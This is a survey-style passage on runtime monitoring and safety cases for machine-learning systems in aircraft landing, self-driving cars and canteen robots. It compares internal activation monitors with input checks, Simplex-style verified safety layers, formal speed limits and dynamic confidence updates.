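In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three monitors on a network that draws a box around the runway. The first checks whether the aircraft is within the permitted approach path. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation and two other properties with those of the training images. The third, the internal monitor, checks whether the activations just before the output fall within ranges recorded during correct detections. The table gives results as shares of all 2,212 test images.

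| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Internal monitor only | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Path and image checks | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Adding the internal monitor to the two input checks caught about 50 errors that they had missed, but also rejected about 80 more correct results. All three together still missed about half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

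The internal monitor also did badly on damaged images. With the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The image check rejected all of them, but the internal monitor caught errors on only 5% of images. This common-cause failure makes an internal monitor a poor replacement for a simple image check.

These results support the claim that internal monitors supply evidence, but not that other checks cannot supply the same evidence. The experiment had no output check, such as the geometric one, and such a check might have caught the same 50 errors.

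### A network that finds runway corners

The 2026 landing study uses much richer internal information. Its network finds the four corners of a runway, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from them. A runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide, so an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

The network receives a square crop of 224 by 224 pixels. A vision transformer divides it into 256 patches and computes an activation of 384 numbers for each. For each corner, the network scores every patch as a linear probe would, using weights learned for that corner. The softmax function turns the 256 scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The predicted corner is the average of the patch centres, weighted by these shares. If two patches centred 105 and 119 pixels from the left edge each get half, the network places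 the corner 112 pixels from that edge.

This last step has only about 1,500 adjustable parameters. Valentin and colleagues kept it small so that it could do little of the runway recognition itself. Most of the recognition has to happen earlier, so its results should be present in the patch activations, where an engineer can look for them.

### A dictionary of 512 components

To make the activations easier to interpret, the researchers built a sparse dictionary with K-SVD, an older alternative to the sparse autoencoder. It contains 512 components (directions that they call "atoms"). Each activation is approximately a sum of at most eight components. This approximation accounts for more than 90% of the variation in a batch of activations that wasn't used to fit the dictionary.

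The researchers fitted the dictionary to about 237,000 activations, five from each of the 47,472 test images. Researchers usually keep test data out of fitting because a method can look better on data used to fit it. The held-back batch came from the same pool, so the 90% figure may be too high for a new airport. This particularly weakens the argument for a monitor, which has to work on images that nobody has collected yet.

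Memorising individual images is unlikely to explain much of the result, because the fitting used no corner positions and 237,000 activations are a lot for 512 directions. The researchers also had a reason to use the test images, because they wanted to know how the network represents new scenes and it had not trained on these. They could settle the issue with little extra work by fitting a second dictionary to the training images and repeating the analysis.

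### Content and style

Valentin and colleagues argue that an acceptable network should at least separate content (structure that the task requires, such as runway edges and threshold markings) from style (incidental appearance, such as haze or colour).

They separate the two without looking at the network's accuracy. The images come from Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, who generated views of the same landing approaches with several tools. Valentin and colleagues used four: the flight simulator X-Plane and the mapping services Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. A component that tracks runway edges should be active about equally often in all four, whereas one that tracks X-Plane's textures should not. For each component, they calculated

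variation = standard deviation of the four activation rates / their mean

As an invented example, a component active in 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of patches has a variation of 0.07, while one active in 20%, 1%, 1% and 2% has a variation of 1.35. The researchers classed components with below-median variation as content and the rest as style. They then displayed the patches on which some components were most active. These showed threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines for content components, and rendering faults and ground textures for style components. The pictures are encouraging, but they cover eight components that the researchers had partly selected by hand.

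Splitting at the median labels half of the components as content in any network, even one that represents runways badly. The split therefore can't show that this network separates content from style, which was one of the two things the researchers wanted to establish. But using the median does prevent them from adjusting the threshold until the results look good, and it doesn't determine every result in advance. For example, it doesn't fix how much the output depends on each half. Repeating the analysis with other thresholds would show how much the results depend on this choice.

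The four sources are a bigger worry because they share features unrelated to runways. Bougacha and colleagues used only good-weather images, and Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that a component for clear skies could therefore count as content. Some of the sources are also more alike than others. Bougacha and colleagues found that runway detectors trained on ArcGIS images worked fairly well on Bing Maps images and vice versa, while detectors trained only on X-Plane did poorly on every other source.

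A component active in 10% of patches from each mapping service and never in X-Plane has a variation of 0.58, while one active only in X-Plane has a variation of 1.73. A component that responds to the look of satellite photographs is therefore more likely to be classed as content than one that responds to the look of X-Plane. The full dataset has a fifth source, Microsoft's Flight Simulator, which can also produce bad weather and night scenes. Valentin and colleagues could use it to check whether their content components remain stable.

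### How much the output relies on content

The next step was to measure how much the predicted corners depend on each component. The researchers used

reliance = response of the output weights to the component × average strength of the component

and added up the results. Content components received 82% of the total. This looks like strong support, since an even division would give 50%.

However, calculating the score for random output weights may give a fairer baseline than 50%. Frequently active components have a high average strength, and they may also vary less between sources than rare ones. If so, even random weights could put well over half of the reliance on content.

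The score can also include reliance that has no effect on the corners. If haze activates a component equally in all 256 patches, the component adds the same amount to every patch's score. Softmax depends only on differences between patch scores, so no corner moves. Removing each component and measuring how far the corners move would be a more direct test, but Valentin and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

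The most damaging result for the argument comes from comparing two versions of the network, one that started from a model already trained on a large collection of images and one that started from random numbers.

| Measure | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error on training images | 1.6 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| Mean error on test images | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| Median error on test images | 1.9 pixels | 3.2 pixels |
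| Reliance on content | 82% | 80% |

The versions were almost equally accurate on training images, but the pretrained version did much better on new images. Internal evidence should reveal this kind of difference. Yet the reliance scores differed by two percentage points, and each varied by about five between training runs. The researchers acknowledge that the score can't explain the difference in test accuracy.

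They can reply that reliance on content is a minimum requirement, which both versions meet, and that the weaker version may use the right features but locate them less precisely. That is plausible, but meeting a minimum requirement is only informative if bad networks fail it, and nobody has shown that they do. The researchers could train a network with a shortcut, as Gerigk and colleagues did with camera positions, and see whether its reliance on content falls. Until then, an assessor shouldn't give the 82% much weight. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability research, and a high percentage on a test that no network is known to fail could easily encourage it.

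### Detecting that the runway is missing

Valentin and colleagues also built a monitor meant to detect, during flight, when an image is "out of model scope", which they define as lacking the content features the output relies on. They present it as a way to monitor the situation representation, which they consider the neglected one of EASA's three monitoring targets.

The monitor first combines the patch activations into one, giving the most weight to the patches that determine the corners. It then finds which dictionary components are present in the result and calculates

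probability that the image is in scope = σ(b + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂)

Each a is 1 if its component is present and 0 if not, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers require b to be zero or negative and every β to be zero or positive. A component can therefore only raise the probability, and an image with none of the useful components can't score above 50%. Suppose, with invented values, that b is −3 and the components present have weights of 2, 1.5 and 1. The probability is then 82%. If only the last component is present, the probability drops to 12%.

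A penalty on the weights reduces most of them to zero. The version the researchers highlight keeps about 34 components and has an AUROC of 0.96. An engineer can also see which expected components were missing, unlike with a general measure of unusualness.

About 78% of the 34 components are content components. The other seven or eight are style components, so the look of a particular image source can count as evidence that a runway is in view. The researchers could exclude the style components and measure how much accuracy the monitor loses.

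The images that the monitor had to reject were crops from the same pictures, with all four runway corners out of frame. The AUROC therefore shows that the monitor can usually detect whether the runway is there, but it doesn't show that the monitor can detect a wrong prediction when the runway is clearly visible, which is the more worrying case in the argument for internal evidence. Guérin and colleagues had already used "out of model scope" for any input that the network gets wrong, and they recommended judging monitors by whether they catch such errors. Valentin and colleagues have not yet tested their monitor that way.

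Even so, a crop with no runway in it is a realistic danger, because the earlier stage that crops the image for the landing system could select a field or a road. The network would still return four corners, since the softmax shares always add up to 1. If those corners happened to form a plausible runway, the geometric check would accept them, whereas the internal monitor might not. The researchers didn't run both checks on the same crops, so how often this would happen is unknown. They also didn't compare the monitor with a simple runway detector, which might work equally well.

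A harder test would need few new images. The pretrained network's mean test error is more than twice its median, which the researchers attribute to runways that are heavily obscured or partly out of frame. They could check whether the monitor gives those images low scores, and count the large errors that the geometric check accepts but the monitor catches.

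## The case for resting safety on a separate layer

Other researchers would leave the network's activations out of the safety argument and rely on a separate, simpler system that limits what the robot can do, whatever the network computes. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) set three requirements for such a system. Engineers must be able to verify and update it separately from the robot's main model. They must also be able to combine it with other safety mechanisms, because no single one covers all of collisions, dangerous plans and misunderstood instructions. Finally, every command must pass through the system before reaching the motors, so that nothing can bypass it.

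Kim and colleagues use the last requirement to argue against relying on training a VLA to behave safely. Such training can make dangerous commands rarer, but it can't stop one the model still produces. An internal monitor with the power to halt the arm can stop such a command. However, Kim and colleagues also want the safety layer to share no parameters or training objectives with the main model. Its monitors should use explicit data, such as planned paths and motor commands, and activations only if the developer deliberately exposes them. Even then, it would be difficult to update the model and monitor separately, because retraining a VLA can change what its activations represent. The monitor would then need retesting and probably retraining.

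### What understanding a design adds to testing

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the difficulty of proving that failures are rare. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50%. Airliners need a catastrophic failure rate of no more than about one per billion hours (about 115,000 years).

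Aircraft makers solve this by examining the design as well as testing it. If the examination makes them 95% confident that the software has no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. They can then begin with a small fleet. If the fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing without failure are enough, and a first year without failure supports a claim about more flying hours in the second.

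This requires good reasons to believe that the design is free of faults. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such reasons unattainable for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training examples and up to billions of adjusted weights. They acknowledge progress in linking concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but think it is still some way from what assurance needs. Their latest revision dates from June 2025, before the landing study described in the previous section. That study does little to weaken their objection, because its measure of reliance on content was almost the same for the better and the worse version of the network.

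Their objection is weaker where failures do less harm. For a target of one failure in 1,000 tasks, testing alone might be feasible, although the tests would have to be a random sample of real use and someone would have to judge every result correctly. This could be enough for a canteen robot that occasionally drops a plastic cup, but probably not for one that swings a heavy arm near people.

### The Simplex architecture

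The best-known design for a separate safety layer is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that has been verified. The fast program goes first and may rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A simple check then confirms that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the final list is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

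For a robot, no simple check can show that a movement is the right one. Simplex therefore uses a weaker test, which is whether the robot could still be kept safe after the movement:

1. An untrusted controller, such as a VLA, proposes a command.
2. A simple, verified monitor calculates what state the robot would be in after carrying it out.
3. If a verified fallback, such as braking, could still keep the robot safe from that state, the command goes to the motors.
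4. Otherwise, the monitor rejects the command and the fallback takes over.

The third step matters because an accident can become unavoidable before the robot has broken any rule, so the monitor has to intervene while the fallback still works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

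Hobbs and colleagues also describe a real rescue. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. It used only the aircraft's motion and the terrain, so it didn't need to detect that the pilot was unconscious. An internal monitor is more like a sensor for the pilot's pulse, which might give an earlier warning but would miss the danger if the pilot was awake and had misread the altitude.

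Engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when the main controller changes, because the monitor's calculation doesn't depend on how that controller works. This is a major advantage for robots whose VLAs are updated often. Engineers do have to show that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the monitor or the fallback, that both run on time, and that both work under every fault considered. Hobbs and colleagues add that the architecture still requires some confidence in the main controller. A VLA that constantly triggers the brakes may be safe, but it will finish few tasks.

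### A speed limit as a formal rule

In formal runtime verification, engineers write a safety rule in mathematical logic and turn it into a program that checks the rule while the robot runs. A rule for the canteen arm might be:

always (distance to person < 2 m → speed towards person ≤ limit)

The arrow means "if the first part is true, the second must be true too". If the nearest person is 3 metres away, the rule holds at any speed. If someone is 1 metre away and the limit is 0.56 metres per second, the monitor rejects a command that would move the arm at 0.8 metres per second and applies the brakes.

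The limit follows from how far the person and the arm can move before the arm stops. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give a standard formula. In their experiments, they assume that the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, that the arm reacts after 0.15 seconds and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, and that a gap of 0.25 metres must remain. For an arm moving at speed v, the distance needed is

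0.25 + 0.15v + v²/5 + 1.6 × (0.15 + v/2.5)

The terms are the remaining gap, the arm's movement before braking, its movement during braking, and the distance the person walks in the meantime. Solving for v gives these limits:

| Distance to person | Highest speed towards them |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.01 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.41 m/s |

If the arm's top speed is 1.4 metres per second, it needs no speed limit when the person is more than 2 metres away. Engineers can then prove that the gap never falls below 0.25 metres, whatever command the VLA sends. The proof assumes that the person walks no faster than 1.6 metres per second, the brakes work, and the sensors measure distance and speed correctly. Each assumption becomes a claim in the safety case, with its own evidence, such as brake tests. Engineers have no such proof for a learned detector that caught 95%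 of test failures. Its result applies to situations like those in the tests, and nobody can prove from its weights that its score will rise before every dangerous movement.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further weakness of monitors that judge one proposal at a time. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous commands, and the robot proposes a new command after each rejection. If every proposal is dangerous and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts one is 40% within 10 proposals and 92% within 50. Many VLAs start from random numbers, so they can easily generate new proposals. A speed limit avoids this problem because it fixes the set of acceptable commands in advance, so a command above the limit fails no matter how many came before it.

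But worst-case assumptions make the robot slow. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of an arm moving objects near a person. With the standard speed rule, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. With a controller that could also steer it around the person, the arm completed 994 laps but strayed further from the planned path.

A formal rule can also fail because of its inputs. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a monitor that applied such a rule to a pedestrian detector in a simulated car. The detector had to recognise any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. It failed to do so in 31 of 100 difficult scenes. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes and caught 29 of the 31 failures. It missed the other two because the network confidently labelled the pedestrian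 as something else, such as a statue, so the rule about pedestrians never applied.

Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the network must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. That works in a simulator, where the true label is available, but a car on the road has no such label. Their monitor uses formal logic but still depends on the network's own output, so it has much the same weakness as an internal monitor.

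### Failures that a monitor inherits

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a guard that checks a self-driving car's planned movements against the same model of the surroundings that the planner uses. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is absent from that model, and the guard approves a plan to drive through them. A monitor that reads a network's activations can similarly miss what the network misses. The independence rules in safety standards are meant to exclude this kind of common-cause failure.

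Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose someone in dark clothes stands in an unlit corner, and the activations are almost the same as when the corner is empty. For any monitor that uses only these activations,

chance of allowing movement with the person there ≥ chance of allowing it when the corner is empty − d

where d measures how different the activations are in the two situations, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always distinguishable). If the monitor allows movement 90% of the time when the corner is empty, and d is 0.05, it also allows movement at least 85% of the time when the person is there. More training can't change this. The network computes its activations from the camera image, so they can't separate the two situations better than the image does. The robot needs other information, such as a depth sensor or a pressure mat on the floor.

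A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a robot fails at 1% of its tasks, or 100 in 10,000, and its monitor misses 10% of ordinary failures. In the second column, 30% of all failures come from a perception error that the monitor always misses.

| In 10,000 tasks | Only ordinary failures | 30% perception errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures missed | 10 of 100 | 7 of 70 |
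| Perception errors missed | – | 30 of 30 |
| Total unnoticed | 10 (0.1%) | 37 (0.37%) |

A safety case that multiplied 1% by 10% would understate the number of unnoticed failures by a factor of almost four. Improving the monitor wouldn't help much, because even if it missed only 1% of ordinary failures, about 31 failures would still go unnoticed. Tests can also understate the monitor's miss rate if they contain too few perception errors. If these errors made up 5% of the failures in a test, the monitor would appear to miss 14.5% of failures, but it would miss 37% in use.

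The assumption that the monitor misses every perception error is extreme, but it is sometimes close to true. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the internal monitor caught only about 6% of the errors caused by the heaviest image noise.

In other cases, the system has the necessary information but uses it badly. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking a bicycle. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, so it never correctly predicted her path. A monitor of the perception system's intermediate results might have detected these changes. The share of failures that an internal monitor can't catch therefore has to be measured for each system, ideally alongside monitors that use outside signals.

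### Separate systems can fail together too

Putting the monitor in a separate system doesn't guarantee independence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists common causes of failure among the defeaters for monitors, including sensors that perform poorly in the same situations. Fog, for example, can impair a camera and a laser scanner at once. A second copy of the same software doesn't protect against design faults, because both copies have them. According to *GURU* (2026), which proposes a safety design for AI agents in engineering, such shared faults are the main common-cause concern for digital controls in nuclear plants, and the established defence is to use different designs.

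Even when two systems are designed differently, it is uncertain how much protection they provide together. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if each fails once in 10,000 uses, we cannot simply multiply the rates and claim that both fail together only once in 100 million. Some situations are hard for any system, they point out, and checking that failures are independent would take an infeasible amount of testing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with safety layers that themselves use large pretrained models, since models from different companies may share training data and design choices.

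Bloomfield and Rushby propose resting the main safety claim on one conventional system and using the others to reduce how often it has to act. Nuclear plants do this with three layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the limitation system fails. The shutdown system has to meet the safety target by itself. The limitation system is still useful because shutdowns are expensive and disruptive.

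An internal monitor could fill the middle position in the canteen. It would pause the arm when a grasp looks poor or a movement seems confused, and the verified speed limit would protect people if the monitor failed to do so. A bad monitor would cause more emergency stops, but no more collisions than the speed limit's proof allows. The developer therefore wouldn't have to prove that the monitor and the VLA fail independently.

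### Plastic on a stove

The speed limit only protects against hazards that engineers can express as distances, speeds and forces. Sinha and colleagues contrast these physical hazards with semantic ones, which depend on what things are and how people use them. For example, a robot can leave a piece of plastic on a hot stove while moving slowly and gently, with nobody nearby. A fire may start minutes later, too late for braking to prevent it.

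It is easy to write a formal rule for this one case:

never (object is plastic and object is on stove and stove is hot)

*GARV* (2026), which introduces a method for checking robot plans, describes two earlier monitors of this kind. Safety Chip blocks actions that break prohibitions written in temporal logic, and RoboGuard checks proposed actions against rules that it ties to a graph of the robot's surroundings. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that robots keep an explicit model of objects and their relations for such checks, because safety requirements concern these rather than pixels or activations.

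But something has to determine that the grey lid is plastic, and this usually takes a neural network. If the network labels the lid as metal, the monitor will work as designed and still miss the plastic on the stove. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the link between physical observations and such labels is often incomplete in open environments. Sinha and colleagues also consider a full list of safety rules infeasible, and suggest that the safety layer may need to understand the world as broadly as the robot does. Such a layer would be hard to keep simple enough to verify.

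Kim and colleagues propose a safety layer with a decision gate, which screens plans for dangerous meaning, and an action gate, which enforces physical limits on each command. In their example, a child runs towards a robot carrying a hot pan. A learned component recognises the danger and raises the minimum distance between robot and child from 0.3 metres to 1 metre. The action gate enforces that distance by slowing the robot down or choosing another route. If the learned component doesn't recognise that the pan is hot, the action gate still enforces the 0.3-metre limit, but that doesn't protect the child enough from burns.

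Semantic hazards are therefore a strong reason to include learned components in the safety layer, but not specifically internal monitors. A probe on the VLA might detect "plastic", but so might a separate vision model that doesn't share all of the VLA's errors. The probe is more likely to add something if the activations also contain information about what the robot is going to do with the lid.

### When a verified monitor can use learned outputs

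In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) studied when a verified monitor can use a neural network's results without losing its guarantee. They started with Perception Simplex, an earlier design for self-driving cars. Its monitor finds obstacles with a laser scanner and conventional geometry, and engineers can prove which heights and distances it covers. If the car's neural network misses an obstacle within that coverage, the monitor brakes. But it has no information about lanes, so it also brakes for objects that aren't in the car's way.

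Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use the neural network's lane detection. The monitor still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane. Bansal and colleagues tested this in simulation by making the main system miss obstacles, and ran each combination ten times. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the main system alone always crashed, and both versions of Simplex always stopped in time. With an obstacle in the next lane, no version crashed, but the car completed its route in 70% of runs with Synergistic Simplex and 10% with Perception Simplex.

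Whether a learned output is admissible depends on its position relative to the function being guarded, here obstacle detection:

- Independent outputs are admissible. Neither function uses the other's results, as with lane and obstacle detection.
- Upstream outputs, which obstacle detection itself uses, are not admissible, because one fault could then mislead both the detector and its monitor.
- Downstream outputs, which depend on obstacle detection, are excluded for now because they would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover.

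The guarantee applies only when obstacle detection is the only function that fails, the obstacles are stationary and the sensors work. If lane detection also fails, Synergistic Simplex can be riskier than Perception Simplex. Suppose that a lane error causes an accident 20% of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time, and a lane error misleads the monitor 50% of the time. When both detectors fail, the chance of an accident is 20% with Perception Simplex, 40% with Synergistic Simplex and 60% with no monitor. These figures are invented, but the ranking of the three cases follows from Bansal and colleagues' formulas.

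Such double failures may not be rare, because two functions count as independent as long as neither feeds the other, even if both depend on the same camera. In the experiment, both results came from the same neural network. A smeared lens could make lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

For internal monitors, the rule on upstream outputs is the most important. A VLA's activations feed into its commands, so they are upstream of what the safety layer is supposed to guard. Under Bansal and colleagues' conditions, a verified monitor couldn't use those activations to decide that a movement is safe. For instance, it couldn't relax the speed limit based on a probe reading that indicates the VLA has detected the person.

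If a probe on the activations can only add restrictions, such as making the arm stop sooner, and can never override the speed limit, a wrong reading leaves the original proof intact as long as stopping is safe. Stopping may not be safe when the arm is holding a hot pan over someone's hands.

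## The case for using internal monitors to keep the argument up to date

A canteen could rely on a verified speed limit to protect people and use an internal monitor only to check whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. The monitor wouldn't have to stop dangerous movements, but someone should investigate if its alarm rate rises.

### Safety cases that change during use

Developers have mostly treated a safety case as a document to finish before a system goes into service. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which measurements from operation lead to changes in the argument. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) adds that developers should reassess their confidence after every change to the argument and use the result to decide whether to keep the system running.

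One reason to keep the safety argument up to date is practical drift, the gradual loss of safety margins during normal work. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself and uses a neural network to estimate its distance from the runway's centreline. To clear the runway faster, the operator might let the aircraft stray further from the line before a backup takes over. Each month without an accident makes the new limit look safe, although the risk has increased.

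### Indicators and their thresholds

The safety performance indicators of UL 4600 are meant to reveal such changes. Denney and Pai build each indicator from a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of operation to measure over. Under one of their indicators, the aircraft may leave the side of the runway at most once in a million taxi operations. This is a lagging indicator, because it counts harmful events that have already happened. A fleet with 1,000 taxi operations a day would need almost three years to measure it.

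Leading indicators are supposed to change before anyone gets hurt, and UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging ones alone. The alarm rate of an internal monitor would be a leading indicator. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that developers specify five things for each condition they monitor. For the canteen arm, they might be:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
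| Assumption | The glasses and lighting are like those in the tests. |
| Signal | The share of each day's 500 tasks with an alarm |
| Threshold | 16% |
| Response and deadline | Switch to plastic cups before the next shift. |
| Person responsible | The canteen's safety manager |

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A threshold gives only a yes or no for each day, and a manager may not want to rewrite the safety case after one bad day. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, adjust the confidence in a claim step by step. They use subjective logic, which keeps evidence against a claim separate from a lack of evidence. Each claim has three values that add up to 1. Belief is the share of support for the claim, disbelief is the share against it, and uncertainty is the share not yet assigned to either. With r observations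 for the claim and s against it,

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Without any observations, uncertainty is 1. It shrinks as observations accumulate, whichever way they point.

The update first adds the new observations to the old ones. It then applies a penalty that moves part of the belief to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. Without the penalty, a long record of good results could hide a new problem for some time. The penalty comes from *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), which represents defeaters as numbers.

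Suppose the canteen arm has worked for 38 days, and the alarm rate exceeded 16% on one of them. Over the next ten days, it exceeds 16% on three. Herd and Heinemann make the penalty proportional to the disbelief from the new observations alone, which is 3/12, or 0.25. If the penalty moves exactly that share of the belief, the values change as follows:

| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
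| After 38 days | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| After adding the ten new days | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| After the penalty | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The arm would then need 180 days below the threshold to bring belief back to 0.925, compared with 30 days without the penalty. The penalty makes belief fall quickly after bad days and recover slowly after good ones, which suits a safety case. However, it also means that 0.66 no longer matches the share of good days, which is 44 out of 48.

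Diemert warns that people easily mistake such values for probabilities of success, and that extra decimal places make them look more exact than they are. It is also unclear at what value an operator should stop the robot. A developer could avoid some of these problems by using the values only to decide when someone has to review the claim.

Herd and Heinemann tried their method on a simulated car that detects traffic cones. The car's network had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in earlier tests. A frame counted against the claim if the network missed at least half of the cones within a set distance, and the method updated the belief in the claim after every ten frames. Belief fell when the network missed cones and recovered slowly afterwards. The simulation shows that the update rule behaves as intended, but not that it leads to better safety decisions.

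A change in one claim can also affect the claims above it. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) calculate this for a whole argument in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. In their example, belief in the top claim is only 0.86 even with complete belief in all the evidence, because the steps from the evidence to that claim add uncertainty. The calculation assumes that pieces of evidence are independent, which they acknowledge is often false when several measurements come from the same AI model. This would be a problem for a safety case that combined a VLA's test results with alarms based on its activations.

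### Performance in each situation

An average can hide conditions in which a component works badly. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore keeps a separate record for each situation, meaning a combination of conditions such as rain at night. When the situation is uncertain, the method divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probability. For example, if rain is 80% likely, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 misses to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. The method also combines the records into an overall estimate, weighting each by how often its situation occurs.

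They first simulated 5,000 observations in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates but remained more uncertain for rare situations. This was an easy test, because the method was always given the correct situation and the failure rates never changed.

They then applied CUBICS to a network that detects people in photographs taken from cars.

| Situation | People | Detected | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
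|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 375 | 218 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% | 0.083 |

The estimate for fog is slightly higher than 5 out of 22 because the method counts half of the uncertainty as success. Five detections out of 22 would normally be strong evidence that the network does worse in fog, but the evidence could be weaker here because several of these people may appear in the same image. Either way, an engineer can see from the fog result that the car should avoid fog or that someone should collect more foggy images, and couldn't see this from the overall figure of 65%.

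The method has three weaknesses in long-term use. If it wrongly records clear-day observations as foggy ones, the network appears to work better in fog than it does. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added, and ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 combinations. Finally, old observations count as much as new ones, so the estimate responds slowly when performance changes. If a network detects 90% of people in its first 10,000 cases and a scratched lens then reduces this to 50%, the estimate is still 86% after another 1,000 cases.

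### What would change with an internal monitor

None of these studies used an internal monitor. Herd and Heinemann took the true positions of the cones from the simulator, and the CUBICS experiment used labelled photographs. A working robot doesn't have these correct answers, so an internal monitor is attractive because it gives a score for every task without anyone checking the result.

The closest study is *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025). It compared the colours of road-sign images with those of the training images and fed the result into a probabilistic safety model for a convoy of self-driving vehicles. The model could switch a vehicle to a safer mode when an image looked unfamiliar. The paper mentions an earlier version of the comparison that used a network's last layer, so replacing colours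 with activations seems technically feasible. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) used a similar model for a self-parking car, with measurements of conditions such as fog and light as input.

An alarm from an internal monitor is only a sign of a possible error, unlike a missed cone, which is an error. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) similarly points out that unfamiliar inputs don't necessarily lead to safety violations. The alarm rate can therefore support the claim that conditions resemble those in the tests, but it doesn't directly measure how often the robot fails.

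A monitor that misses some failures can still be informative. Suppose the canteen's monitor detects 80% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 5% of tasks fail, it raises an alarm on 13.5% of all tasks. If failures double to 10%, it raises an alarm on 17%. With 500 unrelated tasks a day, the daily alarm rate would exceed the 16% threshold on about 5% of days before the change and 70% of days after it. So the monitor could show within a week that something has changed, even though it misses a fifth of failures. But a rise in the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 14%, perhaps because of new lighting, would look the same, so someone has to watch recordings to find out which has happened.

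Software updates can also make internal monitors less reliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two language models, then retested the same probes after changing the models. Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Additional training lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Duan selected some of the affected probes and repaired them without new labels by realigning the new activations with the old ones.

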